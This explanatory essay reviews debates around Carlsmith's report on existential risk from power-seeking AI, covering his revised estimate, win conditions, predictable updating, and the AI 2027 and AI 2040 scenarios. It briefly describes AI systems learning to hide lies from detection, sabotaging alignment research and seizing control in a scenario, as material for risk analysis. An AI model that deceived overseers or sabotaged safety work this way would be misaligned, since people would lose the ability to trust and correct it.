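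Commenters on the post thought he was reading too much into one case. One listed government responses that had gone better, including work on the Y2K bug and the programme to track dangerous asteroids. Another wrote that activists normally expect significant legislation to take six to ten years, with many failures along the way, and gave the example of an eight-year, $100 million campaign that helped Medicare win the right to negotiate drug prices. By that standard, 2022 was too early to call the effort a failure. But if campaigns take this long, a warning shot two years before AGI could be too late for legislation. A third commenter, credited as "Daniel K." and probably Kokotajlo, suggested there might still be a 10% chance that governments would behave sensibly about AGI.

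People may also disagree about what counts as a warning. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern on the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Gwern argued that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw, not something they observe. If nothing terrible happened, somebody can always call the incident a minor, easily fixed bug. *Preparing for a warning shot* is more hopeful that warnings will come, because AI systems are better at some tasks than others and progress may be slower than early writers on AI safety assumed. But its author thinks almost nobody is working out what to do when one comes.

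Carlsmith didn't think warnings would be enough either. He points out that punishing a system for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that people would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer even if nobody has solved the underlying problem. He compares this with climate change, where emissions kept rising even after scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

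### Lifland's win conditions

Lifland thought Carlsmith should have asked how likely the world is to reach a "win condition", a state in which no actor will deploy an AI system that disempowers humanity. He borrowed the idea from strategy board games, where players often aim for a position from which they are likely to win. He thought Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to ask whether some particular set of systems will cause a catastrophe, which makes it easy to forget how many actors have to behave well.

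Suppose, as an invented example, that once APS systems are feasible, there is a 5% chance each year that somebody deploys one that could disempower humanity. The chance that this happens at least once is 40% over 10 years and 79% over 30. Getting through the first few years safely isn't enough unless people use them to bring the annual risk close to zero. The annual risk could even rise, since Carlsmith expects more and more actors to become able to build these systems unless somebody tries to prevent it. Extra years before the systems exist don't carry this risk, which is a reason to prefer a later arrival even if researchers would use time equally well before and after.

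Carlsmith agreed that his report could have put more emphasis on reaching a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he thought that discussing win conditions more broadly would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people would misuse AI that works as intended and whether something unrelated to AI would cause a catastrophe. Lifland accepted that those questions were outside the report's scope, but he still thought it important to know which states would be stable enough to prevent even the obvious AI catastrophes.

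Lifland gives the example of the major developers agreeing to slow down, an idea he credits partly to a conversation with Carlsmith. They could use safe AI systems that fall short of APS to watch for dangerous ones while doing a great deal of alignment research. This would require rivals to keep cooperating for as long as the research takes, which Soares doesn't think they can do. He prefers a "pivotal action", in which people use a sufficiently safe and powerful AI system to stop any other AI from destroying the world. That would not require lasting agreement between rivals.

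## Carlsmith's revision from 5% to over 10%, and later changes of view

Carlsmith announced his revision in a one-sentence note, dated May 2022, in the abstract of his report, and repeated it in the introduction. He wrote that since he made the report public in April 2021, his estimate "has gone up, and is now at >10%". He gave no reasons in the note and no new credences for the six premises. The note is still in the August 2024 version of the report.

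Carlsmith had already reached the new figure by March 2022, when he gave a talk to Harvard students, later posted as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*. After going through his 2021 credences, he said he had since become more worried, "especially for premises two through five". These cover the incentives to build APS systems, the difficulty of alignment, a trillion-dollar failure and permanent disempowerment. "Especially" allows for some change to the first premise, timelines, but he didn't mention one. He also said he hadn't pinned down his current estimates, so he may never have had a full set of revised credences.

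Carlsmith also told the audience he was concerned that using so many premises had pushed his total down, which was Soares's complaint. He was "disturbed" by how much his reviewers disagreed, with some at 70% or 80% and others close to zero, and said he was taking this into account in a hazy way.

### What the arithmetic allows

Carlsmith's 2021 credences multiply to 5.1%, so his total had to roughly double to exceed 10%. The table changes one credence at a time and leaves the other five at their 2021 values.

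| Premise | 2021 credence | Total if this credence were 100% | Credence needed for a 10% total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 7.9% | None is high enough |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% | None is high enough |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 12.8% | 78% |
| Trillion-dollar failure | 65% | 7.9% | None is high enough |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 12.8% | 78% |
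| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | None is high enough |

The timelines premise therefore can't explain the revision by itself. Doubling the disempowerment premise from 40% to 80% would raise the overall estimate to 10.3%. Carlsmith had told Soares he was considering a change to that premise, but this doesn't show that it caused the revision. Doubling the alignment premise would have the same effect. Much smaller changes to several premises at once would also be enough. For example, credences of 95%, 48%, 77% and 48% for premises two to five give 10.4%. Several smaller changes fit his remark in the talk better than one very large change does.

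If he kept his timelines credence at 65%, a total above 10% implies a conditional risk above 15.4%, about twice the original 7.9%.

Timelines could still have influenced the revision despite this arithmetic. If Carlsmith had come to expect APS systems around 2035 instead of 2055, his credence in their arrival by 2070 might hardly have changed, but he could have raised his probabilities for the alignment and failure premises because people would have less time to prepare. He has not given this as a reason for the revision, though, and he had told Soares that he saw little connection between how hard alignment is and when the systems arrive.

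### Carlsmith's explanation in 2023

He explains the revision most fully in his essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). He writes that he realised fairly soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. Combined with his 65% estimate on timelines, that figure implied that if he saw APS systems arrive, he would be about 92% confident that humanity would be all right. When he imagined facing a machine that outperforms people at science, strategy and persuasion, or billions of such machines, he expected to be "more than 8% scared".

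This is a reason to raise the conditional risk, regardless of when advanced AI arrives. In a footnote, Carlsmith thanks Kokotajlo for pointing out some of these dynamics years earlier, and cites his review. So Kokotajlo, who had short timelines, may have helped change Carlsmith's mind, but apparently by getting him to think about the conditional risk.

Carlsmith notes that someone with a flying phobia shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash now just because they know they will panic on the plane. He still trusts his future self more about AI, because that person will have seen much more of what AI is like. Whether or not that reasoning is right, forecasting his own fear led him to check a number that his credences had implied all along and that he didn't believe.

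In the essay, Carlsmith also explains that consistent beliefs limit how much people should expect to change their minds. Your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one, so the chance of your estimate later growing by a factor of *x* is at most 1/*x*. In 2021, Carlsmith should therefore have seen at most a 50% chance of ever doubling his 5% estimate, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. He allows that worrying evidence in between may have justified the change, but suggests a simpler explanation, that he "was just wrong."

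Some increases in worry are predictable, though. In an example Carlsmith got from the AI researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after one mile. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and your risk will then rise to 10%. With Carlsmith's 2021 credences, learning that APS systems will definitely arrive by 2070 similarly raises the total risk from 5.1% to 7.9%. Going higher requires some other change, such as evidence that the waterfall is big or a decision that the first estimate was wrong.

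The estimate can rise above the 7.9% limit if APS systems are more dangerous when they arrive sooner. Carlsmith gave roughly a 20% chance of APS systems by 2030. Learning that they will arrive by then could raise his 5.1% estimate as much as fivefold, to about 26%, but only if early arrivals accounted for all of the risk. For someone who thinks preparation time is very important, news about dates can therefore matter much more than the 7.9% limit suggests.

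The same rule creates a problem for reviewers with very low estimates. Thorstad, who had given 0.00002%, has since called that figure "too generous" and doubts that estimating AI risk makes good methodological sense. Carlsmith calculates that someone at 0.00002% should expect at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises their estimate above 0.2%. If they also think that very impressive AI is more likely than not, their estimate should still be below 0.00004% after it arrives. If seeing it raised their estimate to 1%, they would have to conclude that their original number was badly wrong.

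### Timelines moved, but Carlsmith's published total did not

Carlsmith announced a condensed version of the report, written for an Oxford University Press collection, in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2023). According to a third-party *Summary*, his estimate there was still above 10%. The *Summary* also gives updated figures for the Metaculus forecasts he had set beside his own 65% estimate. By September 2023, Metaculus users had raised their probability of machines matching human intelligence by 2040 from 54% to more than 90%, and had moved their median date for the first weakly general AI from 2038 to 2027.

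In October 2023, Carlsmith responded to the superforecasters' overall estimate of 1%. He had moved only somewhat toward their view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He gave neither a new overall estimate nor a new credence on timelines, and he doesn't seem to have published either since.

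AI progress since then has made it hard to defend a 35% chance that APS systems will still be infeasible in 2070. In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast that AI systems were already writing huge amounts of the code at Anthropic and OpenAI, although they hadn't fully automated AI research. If Carlsmith's 2022 estimate still assumed a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, replacing that with near certainty would raise a total of just over 10% to just over 15%.

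Soares doesn't seem to have published a newer pair of estimates either. The title of his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a claim about conditional risk but doesn't give a date.

### AI 2027 and its authors' forecasts

Kokotajlo and Lifland have said much more about timelines since 2022. Both worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027, and China steals the leading American company's model. AI then takes over AI research and in about a year advances from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

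The company notices signs that its AI is sabotaging alignment research, and an employee leaks them to the press. A committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, they keep racing, and by 2030 misaligned AI controls almost everything and kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company uses its lead of a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI, and this works.

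In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland described how the team chose the date. When he began the first draft in early 2024, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, which had moved somewhat later by the time they published. Everyone on the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years. This is broadly in line with Kokotajlo's 2021 estimate of a 50% chance of APS systems by 2030. In his 2022 review, Lifland gave only a 65% chance by 2070, so he may have shortened his timelines considerably, although one of the most likely years can still have a fairly low probability.

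Less evidence is available about Lifland's risk estimate. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, said the team found the ending in which everyone dies more likely, and Lifland didn't object. That suggests a conditional risk above 50%, compared with 46% in his 2022 review. But a choice between two written endings is too crude to show that he changed his mind, let alone that shorter timelines were the reason.

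The interview offers better evidence about preparation time. The authors spent a while trying to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months. They couldn't make one realistic, because a longer slowdown required geopolitical assumptions they found hard to believe. Lifland said all the authors would agree that the people in the slowdown ending couldn't be very confident of success and that the intelligence explosion was still uncomfortably fast. The authors therefore thought more time would help.

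In his August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo called superintelligence in 2030 "a bit of a long timeline scenario." His co-author Thomas Larsen had 2030 as his median. Kokotajlo updated his timelines without giving a new probability of catastrophe, so it is unclear from the interview whether his risk estimate changed with them.

He became more hopeful about how people would respond. In 2025 he had told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that international regulation could slow AI down but that he didn't expect any. In the 2026 interview he was encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 AI company employees, who wanted governments to be able to slow AI development and to coordinate on it internationally. He said OpenAI and Anthropic broadly endorsed it. News like this can lower someone's estimate of the conditional risk without changing when they expect superintelligence.

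### What "AI 2040: Plan A" would use a delay for

In July 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and others published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that recommends a course of action instead of predicting what will happen. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the plan addresses five problems, in order of priority: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, job losses, and terrorism with weapons such as engineered pathogens.

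The agreement would require all new AI research and training to take place in data centres with international inspectors, who would make sure the activity is logged and published. Separate data centres would serve ordinary users, whose conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo expects open research to help alignment. Inspectors could check that developers follow rules about which kinds of training are safe. Outside scientists could study how a misaligned system was trained, argue about what went wrong, and object to a risky new method while a company was still trying it.

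Publishing the research would also help companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or government controls all the most advanced AI. This wouldn't necessarily lower Carlsmith's estimate, which doesn't include misuse.

Whether ten years would be enough for alignment depends on the kind of work that remains. In Soares's toy model, the pieces of research take 25 years, so moving superintelligence from four years away to 14 would achieve nothing. The plan makes most sense if researchers can do much of the necessary work within a decade, especially by studying increasingly capable systems. Carlsmith's replies to Soares describe that kind of progress.

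A delay could also make the final stage faster. Countries would keep building data centres during the agreement, and if it broke down they could race with far more computing power. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, has compared this build-up to dry tinder. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times more computing power would make AI research about three times faster, and 100 times more would make it about ten times faster. At the tenfold speed, if the step from fully automated AI research to superintelligence would otherwise take a year, it would take about five weeks.

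Carlsmith's report explains that such speed is dangerous because it leaves less time to learn from failures and correct them, causes more upheaval, and turns a small lead in calendar time into a large advantage in capability. The plan's safeguard is to make the new data centres easy to destroy, so that if the deal collapsed, countries would lose the computing power they had added under it and return to roughly where they started. Kokotajlo thinks the plan could go ahead without this safeguard, but at greater risk.

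The plan also assumes political cooperation, which the *AI 2027* team had found very hard to write into a realistic ending. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that political leaders would see AI in these terms by 2028, and thought a government worried enough to act might simply take over the AI companies. Kokotajlo regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario before the agreement with China. He now thinks serious regulation within the United States would probably come first and make an agreement easier to reach.
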